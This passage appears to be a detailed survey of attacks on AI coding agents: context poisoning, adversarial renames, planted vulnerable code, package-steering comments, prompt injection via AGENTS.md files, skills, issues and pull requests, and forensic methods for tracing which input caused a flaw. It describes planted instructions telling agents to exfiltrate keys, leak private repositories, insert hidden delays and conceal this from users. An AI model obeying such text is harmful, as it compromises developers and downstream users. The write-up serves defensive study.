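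In another case, GPT 4.1 had to write a function that redirects visitors only to addresses within a given domain, such as `example.com`. Its original code accepted the domain itself and any address ending in `.example.com`. After a rename, its code left out the dot before the domain, so it accepted any address ending in `example.com`, including `attackerswebsiteexample.com`. Across all the models, the attacks produced 17 CWE types.

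The renames may be easier to notice than the missing checks. The researchers used CodeBLEU, which measures how closely two pieces of code match, to show that their edits look natural. The vulnerability edits scored above 98 out of 100, but that only shows that they were small. A reviewer would probably ask why a function that writes a welcome message is now called `configuredtargets`. `RAW_QUERIES` is a sensible name, but the paper doesn't show how often the search would succeed if it were limited to names like that.

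### Defences that the researchers doubt

Štorek and colleagues doubt that static analysis, which examines code without running it, would catch these flaws. Tools that check code while an assistant is writing it have to be fast, so they rely on simple patterns or small models and are less accurate. Tools that scan a whole repository afterwards raise many false alarms. Both also have trouble detecting missing checks, because whether a check is needed can depend on what the application is for. These arguments are reasonable, but the researchers didn't test them systematically. An ordinary scanner might well have caught the Copilot flaw, since many scanners look for code that pastes a user's text into an SQL query.

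Stripping descriptive names from code before the model reads it would stop an attacker who can only change names. It would also make the model's answers worse, because models rely on names to understand what code does. If developers reviewed the context instead, they would have to check the material behind every request, because nobody knows which ones deserve attention. That would cancel much of the time the tool saves.

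Štorek and colleagues tested adversarial fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the attack, on three small models that classify existing code as defective or not (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5+). Even against the most resistant, the 110-million-parameter CodeT5+, fine-tuning only reduced the attack's success rate from 97.76% to 87.42%, though the average search needed about two and a half times as many queries. It is not known whether the same training would protect a large model that writes code. They have more hope for logging where context came from and for processing different sources separately, but neither is ready to use.

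### Vulnerable code that the model copies

Planting vulnerable code is a cruder approach, since the flaw is there for anyone to see. For the attack to work, the tool has to retrieve the planted item and the model has to copy its flaw. For a planted item $p$, a query $q$ and the set $E_q$ of items that reach the prompt:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(p \in E_q) \times \Pr(\text{flaw in the answer} \mid p \in E_q)$$

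The second factor includes flaws that the model would have written anyway, so an experiment also needs a comparison with clean context.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, used 12,053 functions, each with a vulnerable and a fixed version, from real C, C++, Java and Python projects. The tool searched a collection of the fixed versions. In the attacker's best case, the attacker knows what the developer will ask for and adds the vulnerable function that best matches the request. The tool then retrieves one example and gives it to the model.

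With embedding search, one planted function per query raised the share of vulnerable answers from 29% to 48% for CodeLlama 13B, and from 26% to 42% for GPT-4o. Adding eight more raised these figures only to 53% and 47%. The single planted function reached the prompt for 38% of queries. If CodeLlama's answers to the other queries stayed at the 29% rate, about four in five of its answers were vulnerable when the planted function reached the prompt.

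The researchers also tried BM25, an older search method that ranks code by the words it shares with the query. With nine planted functions per query, BM25 retrieved one of them only 7% of the time, yet the share of vulnerable answers from Llama-3 8B rose from 22% to 33%. Planted code can't influence a prompt that doesn't contain it, so part of this rise must have another cause. Measurement error is a likely candidate, since another language model judged the answers, and its accuracy against manual review was 72% to 84%, depending on the programming language. The increases with embedding search are larger and harder to explain this way.

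The attack is much harder when the attacker doesn't know what developers will ask. For this case, Lin and colleagues grouped the collection into clusters of similar functions and planted vulnerable code that resembled the most typical functions in each cluster. They had to plant about 9,600 functions for 35% of prompts to include one, compared with one function per query when the request was known.

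In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey and colleagues wrote their own vulnerable code instead of choosing from known vulnerabilities. They took a patched function and removed its protection while keeping its purpose. One of their examples lets a user download a log file. The safe version passes the requested file name through a function called `securityCheck`, which keeps the request inside the log folder. The planted version calls `filename.trim()` instead, which only removes spaces at the ends, so a user can request files from elsewhere on the server. The researchers then added a false comment, such as one claiming that the code validates all file paths.

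The 85 planted functions made up 0.7% of the collection, alongside 12,053 clean ones. They covered ten CWE types in Java and C, and each had one test query. Every planted function ranked in the top three results for its query. The attack succeeded for 79 of the 85 queries (93%) with Code Llama 13B, and for 68 (80%) with each of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B and Qwen 3.5 9B, a model from February 2026.

The false comments made little difference: the attack on Code Llama succeeded 79 times with them and 77 times without them. When the researchers replaced the planted functions with safe ones, 25 of the model's 85 answers were still vulnerable, so the poisoning raised the number of vulnerable answers by 54.

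That comparison may not be perfectly fair, because the clean run may have given the model less relevant examples to work from. Gadey and colleagues also measured how closely Qwen's answers resembled the planted functions and the safe originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. The averages were 0.594 for the planted functions and 0.169 for the originals. These averages should be close if the planted functions usually differed from the originals by only a call or two, as in the log-file example, so many of the planted functions must differ much more.

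The measured rate also depends on the judge. The 0.80 for Qwen comes from GLM-5.1, a large language model that reviewed each answer. When DeepSeek-Coder-V2 judged the same answers, it rated all of them vulnerable. The researchers sensibly used the stricter GLM-5.1 verdicts as their main result, but the exact rates deserve little weight because the two judges differed by 20 percentage points.

Custom-made code seems easier for a model to copy than code from old vulnerabilities. For the four CWE types that both studies tested with Code Llama, Gadey and colleagues report an average success rate of 0.97, against 0.67 for Lin and colleagues. The 0.67 counts only queries that had retrieved a vulnerable example, so the comparison is mainly about copying. But the studies used different queries and judges.

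### Would a real request find the planted code?

Both experiments made retrieval easy. In Lin and colleagues' study, every query described a function that was already in the collection. If a function had no suitable comment to use as a query, a language model wrote one from the fixed code. The embedding search ranked the right function first for 79% of queries. The planted function was probably often the unfixed version of that function, so copying it gave the model an almost complete answer. Developers usually ask for code that doesn't exist yet, so the best match is likely to be less close. Lin and colleagues found that the share of vulnerable answers rose sharply once the retrieved example was very similar to the query.

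Gadey and colleagues' queries make retrieval even easier, because each one describes the task its planted function performs. When they reworded the queries to check whether the attack depended on exact phrasing, all 85 planted functions again ranked in the top three. But the reworded queries described the same tasks, so this test doesn't show what would happen if the attacker guessed the task wrong.

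A more useful test used 50 tasks from another benchmark. The tasks involved the same types of weakness but didn't match anything in the collection. A planted function was retrieved for only eight of them, or 16%, down from 100%. Six of those eight attacks succeeded, so the copying rate was still 75%, but the drop in retrieval reduced overall success to 12%.

| Experiment | How the planted code relates to the query | Planted code in the prompt | Vulnerable answers or successful attacks |
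|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, known requests | Best-matching vulnerable function, one per query | 38% | 48% (CodeLlama; 29% without poisoning) |
| Lin and colleagues, unknown requests | Typical functions, equal to 20% of the collection | 9% | 36% (CodeLlama; 29% without poisoning) |
| Gadey and colleagues, matching tasks | Written for the query's task | 100% | 93% (Code Llama; 29% without poisoning) |
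| Gadey and colleagues, other tasks | No match intended | 16% | 12% |

For the same reason, 0.7% is less alarming than it sounds. Each of the 85 test queries had its own planted function, and a larger collection would have made the percentage smaller without making the attack any harder. The number of requests the attacker can predict matters much more than the percentage. Lin and colleagues point out that public projects announce planned features and discuss them openly, so that number isn't always small. Planting one function for a feature that a project is known to be building seems realistic, and it looks much more efficient than poisoning a public collection in the hope of affecting everyone who uses it.

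These experiments used purpose-built retrieval systems, not commercial coding tools. An agent that searches with grep and reads whole files may find planted code more or less often than an embedding search does. But both studies suggest that models readily copy vulnerable code once it is in the prompt.

### Adding security advice to the prompt

Gadey and colleagues also tested their attack against CodeGuarder, a defence that Lin's team introduced in *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025). CodeGuarder splits the developer's request into smaller tasks and searches a separate collection of security knowledge for advice on each. It then adds this advice to the prompt, next to the retrieved code.

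The advice made the attack less successful but did not stop it. The attack's success rate fell from 0.80 to 0.40 with Qwen 3.5 9B, from 0.80 to 0.60 with DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and from 0.93 to 0.71 with Code Llama. In the Code Llama test, 84 of the 85 planted functions still reached the prompt, so almost all of the improvement came from the model copying them less often. The model still often followed the bad example even though the prompt also contained good advice. CodeGuarder also raised the average number of tokens from 1,238 to 2,236 and the response time from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds.

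The results varied by weakness. With Code Llama, the advice cut successful SQL injection attacks from nine in ten to five in ten, but successful cross-site scripting attacks, in which a page runs code supplied by a visitor, fell only from ten in ten to nine in ten. Checking code before it enters the collection could also help by catching planted vulnerabilities, but it wouldn't help against XOXO, where the altered code is safe.

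### Documentation that recommends the attacker's package

*ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) tests an attack meant to make models import a package that the attacker controls. A developer who copies the model's code gets an error that the package is missing, installs it, and runs whatever the attacker put inside. The rest of the model's code can be sound, because the harm comes from the package.

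The researchers added short strings of apparent gibberish to the ends of lines in existing programming examples. They chose these strings to make the text's embedding more similar to those of likely queries. They also added comments recommending the attacker's package, for instance `matplotlib_safe` instead of the popular plotting library `matplotlib`. To write these comments, they collected suggestions from several language models, translated them into eight languages, and kept the version that made a small test model most likely to name the package.

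An attack succeeded if the target package appeared in an import statement in the model's answer. Success rates varied widely. The abstract mentions rates of over 50% for popular libraries such as `matplotlib`, but `matplotlib_safe` exceeded 50% only with GPT-4o-mini (68%) and the small Llama model that helped choose the comments. GPT-4o imported it in 10% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 26%. GPT-4o's rates ranged from 0% for `requstss`, a misspelling of `requests`, to 67% for a fake version of a Rust package. Misspelled names generally did badly, perhaps because models tend to correct typing errors. But a package called `malware_seaborn` succeeded in 53% of cases with both GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, though the rates suggest there were only about 15 test queries.

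These results also depended on retrieval conditions that favored the attacker. The attacker's sample queries came from the same dataset as the test queries, though none appeared in both. For `matplotlib`, an average of 7.4 of the ten retrieved documents were poisoned. With that much poisoned context, GPT-4o looks fairly resistant at 10%. The attack was also less effective when the victim's search used a different embedding model from the attacker's. For GPT-4o-mini, the success rate with a fake version of `sklearn`, a machine-learning library, fell from 45% to 13% with one alternative embedding model and to zero with two others.

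Ye and colleagues also report successful attacks on Cursor and Copilot, but they give no success rates because such tools were too difficult to test at scale. They describe the comment part of their method as closer to an indirect prompt injection. This seems right, because a comment that recommends a package acts as an instruction to the model, while a vulnerable function is only an example to imitate.

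## Repository text that the tool obeys

Prompt injection poisons the context with text that the model treats as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types the instruction into the tool. Coding tools mostly face the indirect form, in which the tool fetches the text, for example from a bug report, and the user is the victim.

An attacker who injects an instruction has to state what they want clearly enough for a model to act on it, whereas a renamed variable gives no hint of the attacker's aim. An investigator who still has the injected text can therefore see what it was for. That doesn't prove that the model followed it, but it gives the investigator something specific to test. Getting the text is often harder. The author of an issue can edit it later, a setup script can download its harmful part from elsewhere, and some malicious files include an instruction not to mention them.

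### Instruction files and skills

Agents are supposed to follow instruction files such as AGENTS.md, so a filter that looks for instructions in untrusted text is little help here. Whether to trust the file depends on who wrote it and how it got into the folder.

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a malicious AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. The company's product had stopped Codex from installing a known malicious package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Staff traced the instruction to install it to the AGENTS.md file, which was in the customer's Downloads folder. The file was about 13 kilobytes long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). It directed Codex to change its machine-wide settings, connect to an MCP server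 of the attacker's choice, and then install the package.

Nobody knew how the file had got there. Forever Security showed that a web page can save a file called AGENTS.md to the Downloads folder without a click. This is a plausible route, but there is no evidence that it happened in this case. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. About half of the company's customers run a coding agent in Downloads.

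The company argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. This seems too generous to the vendors. As the company points out, operating systems already refuse to run a downloaded program until the user approves it. A harness could treat downloaded instruction files the same way.

Skills have the same weakness, and users are meant to get them from strangers. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a skill file that someone submitted to VirusTotal, Google's service for scanning suspicious files. The file contained instructions, presented as maintenance, to send API keys (passwords that programs use to access online services), login tokens and configuration files to an outside server. It also advised the model not to mention this to the user, since that might cause confusion.

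That file had been active for nearly two months without being detected. Most scanners look for known patterns of malicious code, and this file was plain English. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra have seen a steady rise in risky or malicious skill files since the start of 2026, though they caution that some of the samples may have been harmless. A file's submission to a scanner also doesn't mean that anyone fell victim to it. The two marketplace campaigns that Li and colleagues describe are better evidence that malicious skills reach users.

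A package can create an instruction file, so an attacker doesn't always have to add one to the repository directly. In an April 2026 demonstration, NVIDIA used a Go library that checked whether it was running under Codex. If so, it wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to every Go program's main function and to leave the delay out of summaries and pull request descriptions.

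The library must already be running on the victim's machine, and the instruction file extends the attack to the project's own source code through a change that the developer then commits. The AGENTS.md file itself may never be committed, in which case an investigator would have to find it on the developer's disk or in a session record.

### Issues and pull requests

An agent has good reason to obey an instruction file, but it should treat an issue as information about a problem. It still has to read the issue closely, and a request to fix a bug looks much like a request to do something else.

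GitHub launched Agentic Workflows in 2026. Teams describe a task in Markdown, a simple text format, and GitHub turns it into a job for GitHub Actions, its system for running things automatically when something happens in a repository. On July 7, the security company Noma disclosed an attack, which it called GitLost, on this feature. The attacker only had to post one crafted issue in an organisation's public repository, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

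The workflow that Noma attacked started when someone assigned an issue, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). The agent read the issue and followed the instructions in it, fetching the contents of a private repository and posting them in a public comment. The attacker didn't need access to the organisation or a stolen password.

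Reports disagree about whose fault this was. The Next Web's *GitLost* reports Noma's view that no code change can fix the flaw. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames a misconfigured workflow. Both can be right, because no patch will make a model reliably ignore instructions in an issue, but a team can deny private-repository access to any agent that reads strangers' issues.

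Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls this combination of permissions the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. He was writing about a 2025 attack by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, which also started from an issue in a public repository. The issue was worded as a suggestion to give the project's author more recognition, and it led an agent connected to GitHub's MCP server to publish details of the author's private work. GitLost is much the same attack a year later, except that the agent starts automatically.

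Removing any one of the three permissions blocks this kind of leak. An injected instruction can still make an agent write insecure code, since that requires neither private data nor a way to send it out.

GitLost would be fairly easy to investigate because the issue and the agent's comment are both on GitHub, each under an account name, unless someone deletes them. A case from later that month in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing projects, is harder because the person and the agent see different text. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that an attacker could hide instructions in a pull request, and Microsoft's official MCP server would deliver them to the reviewer's agent. The agent could then use the reviewer's permissions to reach sensitive information, and the reviewer would see nothing unusual.

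Microsoft had a way of marking untrusted text for the model, but it didn't cover the tool that returned this text. Such gaps are likely when each tool has to add its own marking. Investigators should look at the raw text that the server returned, since the web page may show nothing wrong.

### Setup steps and error messages

Developers often ask an agent to get an unfamiliar project running. The agent then has to follow the project's setup notes and deal with whatever goes wrong, so the project's author has a lot of control over what the agent does.

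Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated this for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI. Their repository has ordinary setup notes and a Python package that does not work until the user initialises it. When Claude Code tried to use the package, it got an error message containing the command to run. It ran the command, which started a setup script. The script looked up a value in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, and executed it as a command. That gave the researchers remote control of the machine, with all the developer's permissions. The terminal showed two lines, and the second reported that the environment was ready.

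The researchers' claim that every file in the repository passes review is a bit too strong, because a script that executes whatever a server returns is a well-known warning sign, and a careful reviewer would question it. The demonstration shows that the agent carries out the whole chain by itself, from reading the notes to fixing the error, in response to a single harmless request. It doesn't really show that the model is more gullible than a person, since a human developer in a hurry might also have run the suggested command.

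The harmful command was never in the repository, and the attacker could replace it at any time by editing one DNS record. An investigator with a copy of the repository and a full log of the session would learn that the agent ran the setup script, but not what the script did. To find that out, they would also need a record of what the DNS server returned that day.

The same trick works on agents set up to look for vulnerabilities. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, attacked Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex running GPT-5.5. The project's README recommended a security-checking script that came with the project. When the user asked for security testing, the agent ran the script as part of the job, and the script started the attacker's program.

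According to The Hacker News (2026), earlier attacks mostly relied on configuration files, which cause Claude Code to ask whether the user trusts the folder. Anthropic had patched that kind of attack three times in six months. An ordinary README triggers no such prompt. Adding such a prompt would be hard because nearly every project has a README, and people would soon click through the warning without reading it.

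### Review agents in build pipelines

A build pipeline automatically tests and packages a project's code, usually each time someone proposes a change. *GitInject* (2026) studies pipelines in which an outsider's contribution starts a review agent before any maintainer has approved it.

These agents read pull request descriptions, issues, web pages and comments in third-party code. They also inherit the pipeline's privileges. A typical agent holds a token with access to the repository, can post comments visible to all contributors, and can execute commands on the machine that runs the job. In some setups it can start other jobs, which may have more privileges than it does. *GitInject* notes that this combination amounts to Willison's trifecta.

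An approval prompt on a developer's laptop at least gives someone a chance to refuse, but a pipeline runs with nobody watching, and its credentials may belong to the whole project. An attacker who steals the token for publishing releases can reach everyone who installs the software, including people who have never used an AI tool. This is roughly what happened to the coding agent Cline in February 2026.

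### GitSpawn: code that runs before the model reads anything

Some attacks on coding agents look like prompt injection but don't involve the model. In September 2026, the security company Manifold published eight flaws in seven command-line agents under the name GitSpawn. One of Git's performance settings specifies a command for finding out which files have changed, and Git reads this setting from the repository's configuration. When an agent checks the state of the repository in the background, Git runs whatever command an attacker has put in that setting.

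The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that the command runs with the user's permissions, without an approval prompt, and outside the agent's sandbox, the restricted area where the agent normally runs commands. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it ran before the user said whether they trusted the folder. In Qwen Code, it ran before the user logged in, and in Grok Build, it ran at the first keystroke.

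The attack works only if the victim receives the project as files, for example in a zip archive or on a shared drive. The configuration sits in a hidden folder called `.git`, which an ordinary clone (Git's way of copying a repository from a server) doesn't copy. Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, therefore advises teams to stop pointing agents at projects received as files to find out what the projects do.

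The flaw wasn't new. VS Code fixed a similar one in 2021, and another security company, Sonar, described it in Claude Code in April 2026. Anthropic had changed the startup sequence in November 2025 to close it, but Manifold found the same behaviour in a June 2026 version. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) says five of Manifold's eight reports came back as duplicates because other people had already found those flaws. On September 1, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build were still vulnerable, as was Claude Code through a second route. OpenAI disclosed three flaws of the same kind in Codex that day, with fixes.

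In GitSpawn, the command runs before the harness contacts the model, so an investigator would find no injected instruction and no trace of the attack even in a complete log of everything the model read. Version history wouldn't help either, because Git doesn't track its own configuration. Training the model better would make no difference, but an ordinary software patch can fix the problem completely.

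A few attacks fall between the two types. Datadog Security Labs found that once a user has trusted a repository, Codex can start a program named in the project's MCP settings before the user types anything. In Claude Code, a project could change where the tool looks for programs, so that its automatic Git checks ran a file from the repository instead. Adversa AI's *SymJack* mentions an earlier finding of this kind, TrustFall, which affected four agents. In these cases the user agreed to trust the folder, but few people would expect that to run its programs at once.

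### Attacks on real users

Most of the attacks described so far are ones that researchers carried out on their own machines. There are far fewer confirmed attacks on real users, and in several of those the model played only a small part.

In July 2025, an outsider added a prompt to Amazon Q, Amazon's coding extension for VS Code, instructing it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. A GitHub token in Amazon's build configuration had excessive permissions, which let the attacker commit the prompt to the extension's public repository. Amazon shipped the change in the next release, version 1.84.0. Amazon said that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer lost anything. Security researchers had reported the change, and anyone could look up the commit because the repository was public.

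The prompt in that case came with the tool, so users couldn't have avoided it by being careful about which projects they opened. The attack was also an ordinary supply-chain attack up to the last step, where the attacker could have included a program that deleted the files directly instead of a prompt.

Prompt injection played a larger part in the Cline case. Cline used an AI agent that could run commands to sort new issues on GitHub. On February 9, 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a way to exploit this. Anyone could put an instruction in an issue title, use the agent to tamper with files that the project's build jobs shared, and from there reach the credentials for publishing releases. Cline shut the agent down and tried to revoke the exposed credentials, but revoked the wrong token.

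On February 17, someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm. It was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. The release installed OpenClaw without users asking for it, but OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent, so the damage was small compared with what the attacker could have done. Khan said someone had found his test of the attack and used it against Cline. The injection worked on Cline's own agent, and users were affected because they installed the bad release.

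Public records helped with the investigation. *Claude Code transcript* (2026) shows an inquiry held the day after the compromise, in which several AI agents collected evidence and others checked it. The agents could search GitHub, the Wayback Machine's saved web pages, and GH Archive, an independent record of public activity on GitHub. An attacker who deletes an issue from GitHub can't delete it from GH Archive. A private repository would have no such copy, so investigators would depend on whatever the company had kept.

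The malicious file that Forever Security found in October 2026 is also a real attack, but the company stopped it before the package ran. The same month, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension did reach users. Attackers placed it in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice* puts the number of affected users at 5,000 or fewer. The extension sent information about the computer to the attackers and tried to set up remote access, though *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* explains that on most machines the remote access setup would have failed without administrator privileges.

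The attackers poisoned the tool itself rather than its context, so they didn't have to mislead a model. The attack is relevant here because they used stored session records to get further into Cursor's systems. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that they first obtained an access key from Fireworks AI, a company that Cursor used to train and run models. The key gave them access to old agent sessions, mostly from 2025. Some of these still contained passwords and keys, which the attackers then used. An investigator would want session records like these after an injection, but keeping them creates a security risk.

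Injection may be more common than the short list of confirmed cases suggests. A leak may leave no trace in the repository, and a victim who finds insecure code under their own name has little reason to suspect an issue they read weeks ago. Still, the attackers in the Amazon Q and Cursor cases relied mainly on stolen or badly protected credentials, a method that has worked for decades.

### How often injection succeeds

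Recent tests of current agents give very different success rates, mostly because they measure different things.

When Forever Security's researchers reproduced their attack, Codex ran the program named by the planted file in more than 90% of attempts. In most of these tests, the program was a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The researchers also wrote a similar CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. In about half of those tests, Claude Code changed its settings and sent its traffic to the researchers' server, which would have exposed the user's login token. The files and goals differed between the two sets of tests, so the figures don't show that Claude Code is safer.

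Issues can be almost as effective. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Vaughan (2026) describes a Concordia University benchmark in which agents had to fix issues in two real Python projects, SymPy and requests. Singh, Yang and Chen produced 696 malicious variants from six issues. The headline attack success rate is 79%, which Vaughan links to attacks that target AGENTS.md. If an agent rewrites that file because an issue tells it to, later sessions will load the result as trusted guidance, so a single issue could have a lasting effect. Because the variants come from only six issues, they are much less varied than 696 separate issues would be, and the rate might be quite different for other projects.

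Zhu and colleagues' leak rates for Codex were lower but still high for software that holds a developer's passwords. All of these numbers come from attacks that researchers designed to work, so they don't estimate how likely an agent is to obey a random malicious issue on the internet.

The number of attempts matters as much as the attack success rate. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 attempts per scenario, so their results can't be compared directly with a success rate per run. A vendor could truthfully report a very low success rate for single attempts against a model that attackers nearly always defeat after repeated attempts.

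Suppose that an injected instruction works in only 1% of sessions, and that 100 developers each open the poisoned project once. If the sessions are independent, the chance that at least one developer falls victim is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Real sessions aren't independent, because many developers use the same model. A text that fails once may well fail for everyone, which would make the chance of at least one victim lower than 63%. The average is still one victim per 100 developers, because averages don't depend on independence. An attacker who has practised on their own copy of the tool will publish only the wording that worked best, which may succeed far more than 1% of the time.

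## Finding which input caused a bad output

Suppose a developer discovers a security flaw in code that their agent wrote last month, and they still have the complete prompt. It contains 50 items, including source files, a README, an issue and a few web pages. Causal attribution means finding which of these items, if any, made the model write the flaw. Reading them all may not reveal the cause, because the model may have ignored an obvious attack and been influenced by an item that looks harmless.

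### The counterfactual test

In a counterfactual test, an investigator reruns the request without one item, or with an earlier version of it, to see whether the flaw disappears. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) evaluates attribution methods by the same standard: if part of the context led to an answer, removing it should substantially change that answer.

Let $v(S)$ be the probability that the model's code contains the flaw when the context consists of the items in $S$. If $C$ is the full context, the effect of item $i$ is

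$$v(C) - v(C \setminus \{i\}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad v(C) - v(C_{i \to i'})$$

The left-hand version removes the item, and the right-hand version replaces it with its earlier text, $i'$. A result near 1 means the flaw depends on the item, while a result near 0 means changing this item alone makes no difference.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. The distinction matters a lot for code. The variable name `RAW_QUERIES` caused Copilot to write code with a SQL injection flaw, but a search for supporting sources would miss it because nothing in the name supports writing code that way.

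Their method measures how likely the model is to repeat its original answer word for word. That is a poor measure of a security flaw, since a new answer might use different variable names and still contain the same flaw. For code, it makes more sense to generate new answers and test each one for the flaw.

### When either of two files is enough

Testing inputs by removing one at a time can miss the cause entirely. Suppose an attacker has planted the same vulnerable function in a source file and in the project's documentation, and the model copies the flaw if either one is in its context. When one is removed, the model still copies the flaw from the other. Both files therefore get a score of zero, although together they are the whole cause.

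The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, solves this by considering every order in which the items could enter the prompt. It gives each item its average effect at the moment it enters. For $n$ items:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Two files can enter the context in two orders. If the source file enters first, it raises the probability of the flaw from 0 to 1, and the documentation adds nothing. If the documentation enters first, it gets all the credit. Averaged over both orders, each file has a Shapley value of one half.

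The Shapley value has a weakness of its own, which shows up if the model needs both files to write the flaw:

| Score given to each file | Either file is enough | Both files are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing it from the full prompt | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of including it alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each file's Shapley value is the same whether both files were needed to produce the flaw or either was enough. Removing just one file would have prevented the flaw only in the first case, so an investigator should also report which combinations produced it.

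Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, measured how often these problems occur. They inserted a malicious text five times into a long document, or planted five malicious texts in a searchable collection, and had each method name the five passages that contributed most to the output. When they removed one passage at a time, 17% to 34% of the named passages were malicious, depending on the dataset, compared with 75% to 98% when they tested each passage alone. But when they split an injected instruction into two texts that worked only together, testing each passage alone found 14% of the malicious texts.

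Calculating exact Shapley values is impractical for a long prompt. Fifty items have about $10^{15}$ possible subsets, and each would need at least one run of the model. Much of the research is about getting a similar answer with far fewer runs.

### Five methods that researchers tested mainly on questions

ContextCite removes random sets of sources, usually sentences, and records how the probability of the original answer changes. It then fits a simple model in which each source adds or subtracts a fixed amount, its attribution score, with most scores set to zero. In one example, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues added injected instructions to the context, ContextCite ranked the injection as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

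TracLLM (June 2025) finds the passages responsible for an output by elimination. It divides the context into groups, scores each group, keeps the few highest-scoring ones and splits those in half, repeating until only single passages remain. The scores combine Shapley values with the two simpler tests, removing a passage and using it alone. On long documents with injected instructions, 94% to 98% of the passages it identified were malicious, compared with 72% to 90% for ContextCite. It took 6 to 11 minutes per answer, which is acceptable for an investigation but too slow for routine checks.

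By default, TracLLM returns five passages, however many actually caused the bad output. When Wang and colleagues planted a single poisoned text in a collection, the five included it 92% of the time, but at least four of the five were always unpoisoned. The list is therefore good enough to show an investigator where to look, but far too unreliable to establish which passages were to blame.

Asking the model which sources it used takes much less computation, and many developers would probably try it first. When GPT-4o was asked this about poisoned facts in the TracLLM study, 77% to 88% of its citations were correct. The share fell to between 37% and 55% after the researchers added "Do not cite this passage" to the malicious texts.

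*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., August 2025) avoids most of the reruns by using the attention weights the model calculates as it processes text. These weights determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. AttnTrace scores a passage by the five tokens in it that receive the most attention from the answer. When several passages support the same answer, attention is split among them, so AttnTrace repeats the calculation on 30 random selections of passages and averages the results. On one set of questions, 95% of the passages it identified were malicious, compared with 80% for TracLLM, and it took 8 seconds to TracLLM's 135.

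Attention is only indirect evidence of cause. In the ContextCite experiments, a simpler attention score worked nearly as well as ContextCite on one model and poorly on another. AttnTrace therefore also tested removing the passages it identified, and the attack almost never worked without them.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, April 2025) describes RAGForensics, a system in which a language model reads each retrieved text and judges whether it tries to induce the wrong answer. The system removes the texts that the judge flags and retrieves replacements until it has enough clean texts to answer the question. The last step is a counterfactual test: if the model still gives the same wrong answer, Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that poisoning wasn't the cause. In the main experiments, the judge was right about at least 97.4% of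 texts, wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones, and missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones. In additional tests, it wrongly flagged up to 5.0% of clean texts and missed up to 4.7% of poisoned ones.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, which gives each text three scores: how close its embedding is to the question's, how well the text predicts the question, and how likely it makes the wrong answer. RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale and averages them, then sorts the texts into two clusters and labels the higher-scoring one poisoned. Clustering removes the need to choose a threshold. But one cluster will always score higher, even if nobody poisoned anything, so the method needs a separate check that an attack took place.

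| Method | What it needs from a model | What its creators tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Token probabilities | Questions about Wikipedia articles, news summaries |
| TracLLM | Token probabilities, or just the answers with a cruder comparison | Questions, meeting summaries, a healthcare agent's memory |
| AttnTrace | Attention weights, if necessary from a substitute model | Questions, meeting summaries, a healthcare agent's memory, an AI-written paper review |
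| RAGForensics | Answers only | Questions |
| RAGOrigin | Answers, plus token probabilities from a substitute model | Questions |

None of these main tests involved a coding tool. Most are also easier than a coding case because the poisoned text typically states the wrong answer, for instance that Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI, so the investigator can look for text that matches the output. Vulnerable code may match a planted function in the same way, but when the flaw is a missing safety check, there is no matching text to find.

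### CodeTracer: from a flawed completion to a training file

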